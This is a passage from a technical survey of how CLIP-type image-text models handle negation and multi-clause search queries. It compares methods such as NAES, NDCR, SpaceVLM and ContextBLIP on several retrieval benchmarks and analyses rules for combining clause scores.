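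CLIPGlasses scores 96.6% on CC-Neg, slightly below ConCLIP's 99.7%. It scores 34.5% on NegBench's multiple-choice questions about COCO, which it had not trained on, compared with ConCLIP's 25.7%. It also keeps most of CLIP's ability to classify ordinary images, scoring 53.3% on ImageNet, compared with 53.9% for plain CLIP and 51.0% for ConCLIP.

CLIPGlasses' 34.5% is hard to compare with plain CLIP because Alhamoud and colleagues report two scores for plain CLIP on these questions, 39.2% in their main results and 16.3% in an appendix. The comparison for CLIPGlasses lists NegCLIP at 10.2%, which matches the appendix and not the 28.6% in the main results. CLIPGlasses is therefore probably well ahead of plain CLIP, but only on the appendix version of the test, where CLIP does very badly.

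### Scoring with positive evidence

*Negation Through Affirmation*, from November 2026, also builds on the fact that CLIP is much better at affirmative descriptions. Its method, NAES, separates the negated part of a query from the rest. It matches the rest to the images and then corrects the scores of the top 50. If $A$ is an image's score for the affirmative part and $e$ is its cosine with "a photo of a" followed by the denied object, the corrected score is

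$$A'=A+0.3\,g\,(c-e)$$

Here $c$ is a reference value that separates typical scores for present and absent objects, about 0.215 for OpenAI's CLIP. The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for images that match the affirmative part poorly. An image with $e=0.25$ loses at most about 0.01, but this can change the ranking because the top results for a query often have nearly equal scores.

On NegBench's COCO queries, NAES raises Recall@1 from 25.0% to 33.3%. Pokhrel and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, which shows where the gain comes from. For "two wordings", they ranked the images once with the text itself and once with "a photo of" in front of it, then averaged the ranks.

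| Text used for matching | Recall@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full query | 25.0 |
| Full query, two wordings | 26.9 |
| Negated part deleted | 29.4 |
| Negated part deleted, two wordings | 31.7 |
| The same, with images of the denied object penalised | 33.3 |

Deleting the negated clause and averaging two wordings account for 6.8 of the 8.3 points, and only the other 1.5 come from using the clause's content. On video clips, the penalty added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. These results confirm that a model can do well on NegBench's retrieval task by ignoring the negation. Deleting the clause would not help with the two vans, because the query would then fit both equally well.

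The multiple-choice questions do require the negated content. When the negated parts were deleted and nothing else was corrected, accuracy on questions with a purely negated answer was 0.1%. NAES scores such answers by reversing the evidence for the denied object, so that strong evidence of a racket counts against "no tennis racket". This raised overall accuracy on COCO to 70.3%, and using the other answer options to decide what counts as strong evidence raised it to 78.7%. Plain CLIP scored 39.3%. The method also worked with newer encoders, raising a large SigLIP2 model's accuracy from 25.1% to 84.8%.

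Some of this depends on the questions more than on the pictures. When Pokhrel and colleagues gave the method the wrong photograph, it still picked the right answer for 48.7% of the questions with a negated answer, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell by 18.7 points when they replaced one wrong option with a more tempting one that affirmed one object in the picture and denied another.

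NAES uses evidence about whether an object is present, which is not enough to resolve every negation. A bird that is "not fully visible" is still in the picture, and so is a skier who is not looking at the camera. Pokhrel and colleagues adapted the method for NegRefCOCOg, which includes such cases, by comparing each region with the affirmative part of the text and with a version that turns the negation into an affirmation. With two versions of their text splitter, the method scored 60.7% and 64.1%, against 58.0% for plain CLIP, but neither gain was clearly larger than chance. On negated attributes and states, the first version did worse than CLIP (44.8% against 56.9%), though there were only 58 such cases.

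The van query falls between these cases because it excludes text, but only on the van. An image of a plain van parked in front of a shop sign satisfies every clause, yet a penalty for all images that contain text would lower its rank. The penalty has to apply only to text on the van, so the encoders must represent which object the text is on.

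## Splitting the description into clauses and combining the results

If a clause has too little influence in a long description, a natural remedy is to split the description into clauses, score each one against every image, and combine the scores. The clause about text on the van could then count as much as the one about the red shirt, wherever it comes in the query. How well this works depends on the clause scores and the rule that combines them.

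### How NDCR works

NDCR, the method that Li and colleagues tested on ImageCoDe, has six stages.

NDCR splits the description with a module built on BART, a pretrained language model that rewrites text. The module starts with ten random vectors, one for each possible clause. Two layers of attention let these vectors draw information from the description and from one another. A small network predicts the number of clauses. If it predicts three, NDCR keeps the first three vectors. BART can also turn each vector into a sentence, but only so that people can inspect the split. The module was trained on 203,000 complex sentences, each paired with simpler ones.

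CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each of the ten candidates. To score each clause against each image, NDCR multiplies their vectors element by element. A small transformer then adjusts each candidate's results using those of the other nine.

A clause such as "she is smiling" means little by itself, so a module called the modifier restores its context by adding information from OFA, a vision-language model that processes the whole description together with each image. Each clause $i$ then has a set of scores $p_i^+$, one for each candidate image.

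**Negating each clause.** Another small network produces a second set of scores, $p_i^-$, for the opposite of each clause. It does this for every clause, whether or not the description contains a negation. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{neg}}=\sum_i \max\bigl(0.2-\text{KL}(p_i^-,\,p_i^+),\ 0\bigr)$$

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is 0 when they are identical. The loss therefore only requires the two sets to differ by a certain amount. Suppose a clause gives two images the scores 0.7 and 0.3. Its supposed negation could give them 0.96 and 0.04, which favours the same image even more. The divergence would be 0.22, which is enough to make the loss zero.

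To combine the clauses, an attention layer weights each clause and each negated clause using the representation of the whole text, then outputs one score per image, $P_{\text{logic}}$. Li and colleagues call this step a conjunction, the logical term for "and", but its design doesn't force an image's score down when one clause is false, so the network has to learn this from examples.

**Mixing the two results.** The final score combines the clause scores with the output of the logical steps:

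$$P=g\sum_i a_i\,p_i^{+}+(1-g)\,P_{\text{logic}}$$

The network computes the weights $a_i$ and the factor $g$, which lies between 0 and 1, for each description.

The clause scores are also guesses about which image is the target, made with the help of the whole text, rather than estimates of whether each clause is true. Training pushes every clause's score to favour the target image, even if the clause is true of several candidates. In our example, "The man stands beside a van" fits both vans, yet the loss penalises NDCR unless this clause favours the plain one.

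### Results and ablations

NDCR found the right image for 34.1% of ImageCoDe's test descriptions, compared with 29.9% for the previous best model, a fine-tuned CLIP with a module for comparing candidates. Its accuracy was about four points higher than that model's on both video frames and static pictures.

The organisers of ImageCoDe keep the test labels secret, so Li and colleagues asked eight people to relabel the test set for their ablations, in which they removed parts of the system. Scores on the new labels are slightly lower.

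| | All (%) | Video frames (%) | Static pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with comparison module | 27.6 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| OFA with comparison module | 30.0 | 23.6 | 54.6 |
| Clause scores without whole-text context | 19.3 | 16.4 | 30.3 |
| Clause scores with context | 31.6 | 24.5 | 58.3 |
| Logical reasoner without negation | 32.0 | 25.3 | 57.3 |
| Logical reasoner | 32.4 | 25.3 | 59.3 |
| Full system | 32.8 | 25.7 | 59.2 |

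OFA beats CLIP by 2.4 points here without splitting the description. Since NDCR contains OFA, nearly half of NDCR's 5.2-point lead over CLIP may come from using a stronger model.

The logical reasoner and the final mixing together add 1.2 points, or about 28 descriptions out of 2,306. The negation step adds 0.4 points, or about nine descriptions. All the versions used the same random seed, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs. The negation step helped with static pictures, where negated descriptions are rare, but not with video frames, where they are more common, so its small gain is unlikely to come from handling negated clauses better.

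Removing the whole-text context has by far the largest effect, lowering accuracy from 31.6% to 19.3%. That is below the 22.4% that CLIP achieved on the original labels with no training on ImageCoDe. But removing the modifier that supplies this context also removes OFA, the strongest part of the system, so the drop does not prove that clauses cannot be scored separately. The remaining clause vectors come from BART, which was not trained on images, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors do not match the image vectors well. A fairer test would pass each clause as ordinary text through CLIP's own text encoder.

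Another result suggests that matching parts of a text is not enough without also matching the whole. *MulCLIP* (2026) trains CLIP to match whole captions to whole images, and words and sentences to image details. Dropping the whole-caption loss roughly halved Recall@1 in many tests on long captions. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment changed the training rather than the query.

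### How many errors splitting can explain

If other clauses often obscure the pivotal one, splitting should help most on descriptions with many clauses. The table shows how many descriptions each model got right, grouped by the number of clauses that NDCR's splitter found.

| Clauses | Descriptions | OFA correct | NDCR correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 28 | 31 | +3 |
| 2 | 863 | 299 | 304 | +5 |
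| 3 | 1,239 | 340 | 380 | +40 |
| 4 | 126 | 34 | 37 | +3 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

Most of the improvement comes from three-clause descriptions, where NDCR gains 3.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for two-clause descriptions. The groups with four and five clauses are too small to show whether the benefit continues to grow. At four clauses, CLIP with the comparison module got 41 correct, more than NDCR.

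OFA failed on 1,599 descriptions, and NDCR reduced that number by 49, or 3%. Missed clauses may cause few of the errors, or they may cause many that NDCR does not repair. Splitting a description does not help if the model also misjudges the clause in isolation, and the weak clause scores without context suggest this may happen.

NDCR failed on 30 of the 61 single-clause descriptions (49%), where no other clause could interfere, and on 67% of the whole test set. If longer descriptions were no harder than single-clause ones, about three quarters of the failures would remain, so interference between clauses would explain roughly a quarter. With only 61 single-clause descriptions, the true share could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly a half, and their pictures may also differ in difficulty from those of the longer descriptions. Even so, a large part of the problem seems to be misjudging single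 clauses. ContextBLIP's slightly higher score on ImageCoDe, achieved without splitting, is consistent with that.

### Mean, product and minimum

Even if a model gives each clause a useful score between 0 and 1, the rule for combining the scores can decide which image ranks first. In this invented example, the plain van is the right image, but the lettered van fits the first two clauses better and fails only the third.

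| | Red shirt | Beside a van | No text | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain van | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.288 | 0.60 |
| Lettered van | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.683 | 0.135 | 0.15 |
| Plain van, shirt misread | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.096 | 0.20 |
| Image that half fits every clause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

The mean ranks the lettered van first because its two very good matches make up for the failed clause. The product and the minimum both rank the plain van first.

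The third row shows that under these stricter rules, one misread clause can make the right image lose. The man's shirt is now in shadow, and the score for that clause drops from 0.60 to 0.20. The product for the plain van, the right image, falls to 0.096, so the lettered van wins. The image that half fits every clause also beats the right one, although it would still lose under the mean.

In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) studied these rules for systems that combine classifiers, such as face and voice recognition. The product rule follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent. The sum rule, which ranks images the same way as the mean, also assumes that no single score moves far from its starting value. Yet the sum did best in their experiments, and they attribute this to its resistance to errors in the scores.

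A short calculation shows why. An error of size $e$ in score $p_i$ changes the product by the fraction $e/p_i$ and the sum by the fraction

$$\frac{e}{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n}$$

If the model overestimates the lettered van's score for "no text" by 0.1, the product rises by two thirds but the sum by only 5%.

But the advantage of the sum may not carry over to image search. In the experiments by Kittler and colleagues, the face and the voice are both evidence of the person's identity, so a strong voice match can reasonably make up for a poor picture. The clauses of a description are separate requirements, so a strong match for "red shirt" is no evidence that the van is unmarked.

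A weighted mean does not solve this either. *From Transformation to Target State* (2026) describes a search method that splits a query into short visual phrases, scores each phrase's importance, and adds up the matches weighted by those scores. This can reduce the influence of trivial details, but which clause is pivotal depends on the candidate images, and importance scores based on the query alone cannot take them into account.

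Some systems use a hard veto. *OSCAR* (2026) turns a query into several smaller searches and marks each one for inclusion or exclusion. Each search returns a limited number of images. A search for "text on the van", marked for exclusion, could remove the lettered van no matter how well it matched the other clauses. It could also remove the plain van if the search returned it by mistake.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

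Unlike the scores in the table, CLIP's cosines do not behave like probabilities. They usually lie in a narrow range, where multiplying them ranks images almost the same way as adding them. Suppose the plain van's cosines for the three clauses are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.27, and the lettered van's are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.24. The lettered van scores higher under both rules, with a sum of 0.78 against 0.77 and a product of 0.0175 against 0.0169.

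An obvious repair is to convert each clause's cosines into probabilities across the candidates, using the same formula as in the contrastive loss, and then multiply them. This changes nothing. For image $j$, the result is

$$\prod_i \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{Z_i}=\frac{e^{(s_{1j}+s_{2j}+\dots+s_{nj})/\tau}}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between clause $i$ and image $j$, and $Z_i$ is the sum over all candidates for clause $i$. The denominator is the same for every image, so the ranking depends only on the sum of the cosines.

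To give a failed clause a veto, the score must level off once an image clearly satisfies a clause. Extra redness in the shirt then cannot compensate for lettering on the van. One such score is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{ij}-c_i)/\tau}}$$

where $c_i$ is the cosine at which clause $i$ is as likely to be true as false. In the example, let $c_i$ be 0.23 for the first two clauses and 0.255 for the third, with $\tau=0.01$. The product is then 0.63 for the plain van and 0.18 for the lettered one. The cosines are the same as before, but the right image now wins. The difficulty is finding a suitable $c_i$ for every possible clause, because typical cosines vary with the wording and the subject.

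Psomas, Retsinas and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval*, give evidence of how much the scale matters. Their queries combine an image with text, such as a picture of the Temple of Poseidon and the words "at sunset", and the right result must match both. Their collection, i-CIR, includes many wrong images that match only one. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the right images appear nearer the top.

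| Method on i-CIR | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Text score only | 3.0 |
| Image score only | 3.0 |
| Sum of the two scores | 8.2 |
| Product of the two scores | 17.5 |
| Product, after subtracting average vectors | 28.3 |

On i-CIR, the product does more than twice as well as the sum. Scale probably explains part of the difference, because the score with the larger range dominates a sum, whereas multiplying one score by a constant does not change a ranking by product. Adding a constant does change it, which may be why subtracting the average image and text vectors helped so much. On four other collections, the plain product beat the sum by only 0.5 to 5.3 points, so the large difference on i-CIR also reflects its many wrong images that satisfy half the query.

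Psomas and colleagues' method also rescales each score using its lowest value on a separate set of images. Removing this step from a nearly complete system reduced the result from 40.7% to 19.4% on a collection of old and recent photographs of landmarks, but only from 31.6% to 30.8% on i-CIR.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of checking generated images against their prompts, scoring each part separately and giving the whole prompt a single score. Its part-by-part method, Soft-TIFA, asks a multimodal language model about each object, attribute, count and relation. It then combines the answers by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, which ranks images for one prompt in the same order as the product of those probabilities. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect image, as judged by people, Soft-TIFA scored the correct image higher 94.5% of the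 time, compared with 92.4% for the same language model scoring the whole prompt at once. The advantage is small, and the prompts follow fixed templates, which makes them much easier to split than ordinary descriptions.

### Splitting off the negated part

A simpler split separates what a query affirms from what it denies. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) does this without retraining CLIP. A language model turns "a dog but not on grass" into two affirmative texts, one for the dog and one for the grass, which CLIP encodes as vectors $\mathbf{e}_a$ and $\mathbf{e}_n$. SpaceVLM then looks for a direction close to $\mathbf{e}_a$ but more than a certain angle from $\mathbf{e}_n$.

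Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two vectors, and let $\alpha$ be the angle whose cosine is a chosen threshold $t$, usually between 0.90 and 0.95. The new query vector is

$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)\,\mathbf{e}_a-\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)\,\mathbf{e}_n}{\sin\theta}$$

The main formula in *SpaceVLM* has a plus sign before the second term, but the minus sign in its pseudocode fits the geometry. If the cosine between the two text vectors is 0.8 and $t$ is 0.9, the result is about $1.16\,\mathbf{e}_a-0.21\,\mathbf{e}_n$. The method thus subtracts a fraction of the denied concept, much as CLIPGlasses does, but without trained modules.

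The result is again a single vector, even though Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues argue that no single vector can represent "not a cat". They prove that one vector cannot have a clearly positive score with a very large number of unrelated images. But a search only requires the right images to score higher than the wrong ones, and the same objection applies to the impossibility argument by Kang and colleagues.

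The next table shows how SpaceVLM and SpaceVLM-DRC, an extension that Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar introduced in 2026, perform on NegBench's negated queries. The first row gives CLIP's scores on the original captions, without the added negations.

| | COCO, Recall@1 (%) | COCO, Recall@5 (%) | Video, Recall@1 (%) | Video, Recall@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original captions | 29.8 | 54.8 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
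| CLIP | 25.0 | 47.9 | 23.8 | 45.9 |
| SpaceVLM | 29.9 | 55.1 | 26.1 | 49.4 |
| SpaceVLM-DRC | 30.2 | 54.9 | 28.9 | 53.0 |

SpaceVLM closes the gap between negated and original captions. However, the NAES tests showed that deleting the negated part already raises CLIP's Recall@1 on COCO to 29.4%. The retrieval results are therefore weak evidence that SpaceVLM uses the negated part.

NegBench's multiple-choice questions are a better test because answering them does require that content. SpaceVLM raised CLIP's accuracy on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 66.3%. When the correct answer contained only a negation, accuracy rose from 6.6% to 71.8%. On chest X-rays, SpaceVLM raised BioMedCLIP's accuracy at choosing between a finding and its negation from 45.5% to 67.4%. The method needs a language model that splits the text correctly, and Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on small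 parts of NegBench.

Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar, in *Negation Matters*, add three things to SpaceVLM. For "a picture with a girl but no dog", a general language model returns the affirmed part, "a picture with a girl", the denied part, "dog", and a counterfactual, "a picture with a girl and a dog". A second request to the language model classifies the negation as strong, moderate or weak, which sets the threshold $t$ and the size of a penalty. The score for an image with vector $\mathbf{v}$ is then

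$$S=0.35\,\mathbf{d}_1\cdot\mathbf{v}+0.35\,\mathbf{d}_2\cdot\mathbf{v}+0.30\,\mathbf{d}_3\cdot\mathbf{v}-\omega\max(\mathbf{e}_n\cdot\mathbf{v},\,0)$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_1$ is SpaceVLM's direction, computed from the affirmed and denied parts. $\mathbf{d}_2$ replaces the denied part with the counterfactual, and $\mathbf{d}_3$ replaces the affirmed part with the full caption. The penalty weight $\omega$ is 0.45 for a strong negation such as "no" and 0.15 for a weak one.

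On COCO, Recall@1 was 27.2% with $\mathbf{d}_1$ alone, 27.5% after adding $\mathbf{d}_2$, 29.1% after adding the full caption and 30.2% after adding the penalty. The full caption therefore helps, as it did in NDCR. The benefit of the penalty is less certain, because a second experiment without it gives 27.7% instead of 29.1%. The result for $\mathbf{d}_1$ alone is well below the original SpaceVLM's 29.9%, although the two use the same geometry. This 2.7-point gap is almost as large as the 3.0-point gain from all the additions together, and it may come from the splitter or from how the new method sets the threshold.

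On video, SpaceVLM-DRC scores higher than CLIP's score on the original captions, so it must do more than cancel the harm from the negation. Combining several versions of the query may explain some of the extra gain, since averaging over two wordings also helped NAES.

As long as the cosine with the denied part is positive, the formula is a weighted sum of dot products. This keeps the search fast, but it also lets a very good match with the affirmed part outweigh the penalty for a forbidden object.

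### Connectives other than "and"

Multiplying clause probabilities works when all the clauses must be true. Other connectives need different rules, and some do not allow the description to be split at all. *Logic Unseen* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogicBench, which tests nine kinds of logical relation with 51,360 image-text pairs. In its multiple-choice task, a model picks one of four captions, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy of existing CLIP-type models alongside possible rules for combining two independent clauses with probabilities $p$ and $q$.

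| Relation | Possible rule | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion ("the kids, including the boy") | depends on the group | 51.2 |
| Conjunction ("and") | $pq$ | 49.3 |
| Comparison ("faster than") | none | 47.7 |
| Contrast ("but") | $pq$ | 47.0 |
| Disjunction ("or") | $1-(1-p)(1-q)$ | 46.3 |
| Negation ("not") | $1-p$ | 41.5 |
| Condition ("if") | $1-p(1-q)$ | 41.2 |
| Causality ("because") | none | 35.2 |
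| Time ("before") | none | 31.2 |

Using the wrong rule can give a correct image a low score. Suppose the query is for a man holding a spatula or a pan, and an image scores 0.9 for the spatula and 0.1 for the pan. The rule for "or" gives 0.91, while a product gives 0.09, which would probably place the image far down the results. The rule for "if" is logically sound but of little use in a search, because a statement like "If the light is red, the car will stop" is true of every image without a red light.

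Some of the benchmark's examples are debatable. For an image of a man holding a spatula and a pan, CLIP scores the caption with "or" slightly higher than the one with "and" (29.4 against 29.0, as cosine similarities multiplied by 100). Zhou and colleagues count this as an error, but the caption with "or" is also true in the ordinary logical sense, though less informative. Another example says that a road is slippery because of rain, which no photograph can fully show.

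LogicCLIP fine-tunes CLIP on COCO captions that contain logical relations, without splitting the text. Language models write three wrong versions of each caption. The loss has three parts, weighted 4, 2 and 1 respectively: the usual contrastive loss, a loss that trains the model to choose the true caption from the four, and a loss that trains a classifier to identify the logical relations in the caption from its text vector.

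| | Multiple choice, images (%) | Recall@1, images (%) | Recall@1, videos (%) | Recall@1, COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (small) | 38.6 | 27.9 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| LogicCLIP, from CLIP | 81.9 | 39.8 | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| NegCLIP | 55.3 | 39.4 | 59.1 | 41.5 |
| LogicCLIP, from NegCLIP | 85.7 | 42.3 | 59.3 | 44.4 |
| People | 96.3 | | | |

The multiple-choice gains are very large, but they may come partly from differences in writing style. In both the training data and the benchmark, people wrote the right captions and the same five language models wrote the wrong ones. A model could learn to tell them apart by style without checking their logic against the image. Zhou and colleagues do not report a test with the images removed, which would show how much this shortcut helps.

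The retrieval gains are much smaller. LogicCLIP improves on plain CLIP by about 12 points on COCO, but ordinary fine-tuning on COCO brings the same improvement. Adding the logical training to NegCLIP, which had already been trained on COCO, improved retrieval by 2.9 points on LogicBench's images and only 0.3 on its videos.

### What splitting can break

Splitting a description can lose information even when its clauses are joined by "and", most plainly when a pronoun in one clause refers to something in another. If "A man stands beside a van. It has no text" is split into two clauses, the second fits any image of something without text. About two in five of ImageCoDe's descriptions contain such a reference.

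A splitter can replace "it" with "the van", but that does not fully solve the problem. The query might become "A man wears a red shirt" and "A man stands beside a van". An image with a red-shirted man in the distance and a man in blue beside the van satisfies both clauses but not the original description, because the split removed the requirement that both clauses describe the same man. Combining the results then repeats the binding error that CLIP makes with colours and objects.

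A comparison states a relation between two things. "The left cup is fuller than the right one" cannot be split into a clause about each cup, because either cup may be nearly full or nearly empty. The splitter has to leave such a sentence whole, so the model must still judge the relation in one step, as it would without splitting.

Tools for splitting captions also make mistakes. The developers of *SPECS*, a 2025 measure of how well long captions fit images, tried several standard methods of grammatical analysis, including software that links pronouns to their nouns, but found them unsatisfactory, slow or technically hard to use. They instead used hand-checked rules. These rules don't split off an opening phrase that starts with "The", because it probably repeats something already mentioned. They also keep a prepositional phrase with the noun before it, so "No text on the van" would stay in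 one piece. Where the caption is cut may matter less when the whole caption remains available. In *MulCLIP*, two ways of splitting the training captions gave average Recall@1 scores of 70.2% and 69.8%.

Formal logic offers a way to keep the links between clauses. *Neurosymbolic Inference On Foundation Models For Remote Sensing Text-to-image Retrieval* (2025) presents a system for satellite and aerial images in which a language model translates the query into a logical formula. An object detector then finds the possible objects with their locations and probabilities, and the system calculates how probable it is that the image satisfies the formula. For the van query, such a formula could be

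$$\exists x\,\exists y:\ \text{man}(x)\wedge\text{redshirt}(x)\wedge\text{van}(y)\wedge\text{beside}(x,y)\wedge\neg\exists z\,\bigl(\text{text}(z)\wedge\text{on}(z,y)\bigr)$$

In words, there is a man $x$ in a red shirt beside a van $y$, and there is no text $z$ on that van. The clauses about the van's position and about text both contain $y$, so they must both be true of the same van. A shop sign in the background no longer counts against the image, because it is not on the van.

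The formula relies on accurate inputs from both the language model and the detector. The language model may translate the same query differently each time, so the system samples several translations to estimate the uncertainty. Detector errors are a more serious problem for a negated clause. If the detector overlooks small lettering by a van's rear bumper, the system treats the van as a perfect match for "no text".

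## Models that read the text and the image together

A cross-encoder or a multimodal language model receives the whole query together with one image, so it can relate the words "no text on the van" directly to the part of the image that shows the van. It needs neither a splitter nor a logical formula. If most errors come from compressing each input into one vector, these models should make far fewer errors.

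### Cross-encoders on ImageCoDe

In early tests without fine-tuning, the cross-encoders ViLBERT (19.3%) and UNITER (19.8%) did worse than CLIP (22.4%), and training widened the gap. After fine-tuning on near-identical images, with an added module for comparing candidates and information about frame order, ViLBERT reached 24.5%, UNITER 25.7% and CLIP 29.9%. Krojer and colleagues give CLIP's greater size, larger training collection and contrastive training as possible reasons for its lead.

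Later cross-encoders scored higher than CLIP. Most of the scores below come from Lin and colleagues, but the fine-tuned score for ALBEF comes from McGill NLP's leaderboard.

| | Zero-shot, all (%) | Zero-shot, video (%) | Zero-shot, static (%) | Fine-tuned, all (%) | Fine-tuned, video (%) | Fine-tuned, static (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 22.4 | 15.6 | 47.8 | 29.9 | 22.0 | 59.8 |
| ALBEF | 27.7 | 15.7 | 73.3 | 33.6 | 22.7 | 74.2 |
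| BLIP | 28.1 | 15.9 | 74.4 | 34.1 | 22.7 | 77.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 29.4 | 16.3 | 79.2 | | | |
| NDCR | | | | 34.1 | 26.1 | 64.3 |
| ContextBLIP | 31.0 | 18.8 | 77.1 | 35.7 | 24.4 | 78.5 |

Without fine-tuning, BLIP beats CLIP by 26.6 points on static pictures but by only 0.3 on video frames. Assembling the sets with CLIP's own vectors probably exaggerates this contrast, because it makes the static pictures harder for CLIP and the video frames easier. Some of BLIP's advantage on static pictures may therefore come from its different image encoder and not from joint processing. BLIP can also work as a dual encoder, so running it both ways on the same sets would help separate the two causes, but Lin and colleagues give only one score.

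Plain fine-tuned BLIP already equals NDCR's overall score without splitting the description.

### How ContextBLIP works

ContextBLIP keeps BLIP's weights fixed and adds an adapter, a small trainable network with about 2.4 million parameters, compared with BLIP's 223 million. The adapter takes the patch vectors from four of the image encoder's 12 layers and shrinks each vector to half its length. It then combines the four results, restores the original length and adds the outcome to the encoder's normal output. If $X^l$ stands for the patch vectors at layer $l$, the new output is

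$$X'=X^{12}+\text{Up}\bigl(\text{Down}_3(X^3)+\text{Down}_6(X^6)+\text{Down}_9(X^9)+\text{Down}_{12}(X^{12})\bigr)$$

This lets fine visual detail from the earlier layers reach the end of the encoder directly. BLIP's fusion layers then combine the patches with the words, and a final layer outputs the match score.

Lin and colleagues trained the adapter on captioned photographs with two losses. One teaches the model to tell true image-text pairs from false ones, with two similar-looking false pairs for every true pair. The other uses text-guided masking, which removes the quarter of the image patches that receive the most attention from the text in the fusion layers. A small decoder then has to reconstruct their pixels from the remaining patches and the text. This is meant to make the adapter preserve the details that the words describe. However, attention only picks out patches that the model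 already connects with the text, so if the model overlooks a phone number by the van's bumper, masking will rarely select that patch.

Up to this point, the model scores each image separately. For the fine-tuned version, Lin and colleagues trained the whole model on ImageCoDe, froze it, and then added a two-layer transformer that lets the ten candidate images influence each other's scores.

Fine-tuned ContextBLIP scores 35.7%, 1.6 points above NDCR, a difference of about 37 of the 2,306 test descriptions. It does much better than NDCR on static pictures and slightly worse on video frames. Most of its lead over CLIP comes from BLIP. On video frames, fine-tuned BLIP scores 22.7% and ContextBLIP 24.4%. ContextBLIP's score falls to 23.0% without the masking loss and to 23.4% without the comparison across candidates.

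On the validation set, ContextBLIP's lead over NDCR shrank from 9.7 points on single-clause descriptions to 7.1 points with two clauses and 2.6 points with three. ContextBLIP still failed on 36 of the 72 single-clause descriptions, where no other clause could interfere, which suggests that joint processing leaves other sources of error unsolved.

### Multimodal language models

Lin and colleagues also compared ContextBLIP with GPT-4V, though the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They drew three samples of 50 descriptions for each type of image, gave GPT-4V all the candidates and asked for the number of the best match. On video frames, GPT-4V was right 20% to 22% of the time and ContextBLIP 20% to 26%. On static pictures, GPT-4V was right 44% to 54% of the time and ContextBLIP 78% to 82%. A single sample of 50 has a margin of error of more than 10 points, but the difference on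 static pictures is too large and consistent to be chance.

A language model helps most clearly with negation. LLaVA does much better than CLIP models on NegBench's multiple-choice questions, even though its image encoder is a large CLIP model. That encoder's output must therefore contain much of the visual information the questions require. LLaVA passes this output through a learned projection to Vicuna, a language model. Much of the improvement probably comes from Vicuna's training on general text, which contains many affirmations and negations, whereas CLIP's text encoder learned from captions that rarely contain negation. The test format may help too, because LLaVA receives all four answers at once and can compare them, while CLIP scores each answer separately.

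LLaVA is poorly suited to searching a photo collection, though. It generates text from a prompt, which can easily hold four captions but not a whole collection. It could score the photos one at a time, but it would have to process every image again for each new query.

Published ImageCoDe rankings are of little use for judging newer models. The official leaderboard has no entry from a multimodal language model, and Wizwand's *SOTA IMAGECODE benchmarks and papers with code*, a page that collects benchmark results, still lists ContextBLIP first on the validation set with 38.5%.

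*VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026), a more recent test, covers similar visual differences with much shorter texts. It contains about 13,000 questions, such as "In which image is the apple peeled more?", on pairs of very similar images. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking did best of the 12 models tested. People answered a tenth of the questions for comparison.

| Type of difference | Guessing (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5-thinking (%) | People (%) |
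|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added or missing | 23.2 | 60.6 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| Colour, size or other attribute | 35.9 | 51.5 | 83.6 | 92.0 |
| Number of objects | 48.9 | 58.2 | 79.9 | 97.0 |
| Camera viewpoint | 42.1 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 98.0 |
| Position or movement | 36.6 | 42.4 | 59.9 | 95.0 |
| Order in time | 50.0 | 52.7 | 60.2 | 93.0 |
| Average of all ten types | 43.3 | 61.6 | 77.8 | 95.5 |

GPT-5-thinking's accuracy is about two thirds of the way from chance to human level, but only about a quarter of the way for order in time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones probably score higher.

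Each question names the detail to check, so these errors can hardly come from missing one clause among several. They must come mostly from the visual comparison or the reasoning about it. The weakest categories also resemble ImageCoDe's video frames, where the target often differs from its neighbours in a position or a stage of a movement, so a model that processes every clause correctly could still choose the wrong frame.

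Accuracy also depends on the number of objects in the picture. In a controlled test with simple shapes, GPT-4o had to identify what had appeared or disappeared between two images. It was almost always right with four or fewer objects, but its accuracy fell below 60% with more than 32. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

### Reranking and the shortlist ceiling

To save computation, search systems usually give a joint model only a shortlist chosen by a dual encoder. This limits what the joint model can achieve. If the shortlist has $K$ images, then

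$$\text{final accuracy}=\text{Recall@}K\times a$$

where $a$ is the share of shortlisted targets that the reranker puts first. If 70% of targets reach the shortlist and the reranker is right on 90% of those, the system finds $0.70\times 0.90=63\%$ of them. Even a perfect reranker could not exceed 70%.

A longer shortlist raises the maximum possible final accuracy. If it contained 90% of targets and $a$ stayed the same, final accuracy would be 81%. But the computation grows with the length of the list, and $a$ will probably fall as more wrong images are added.

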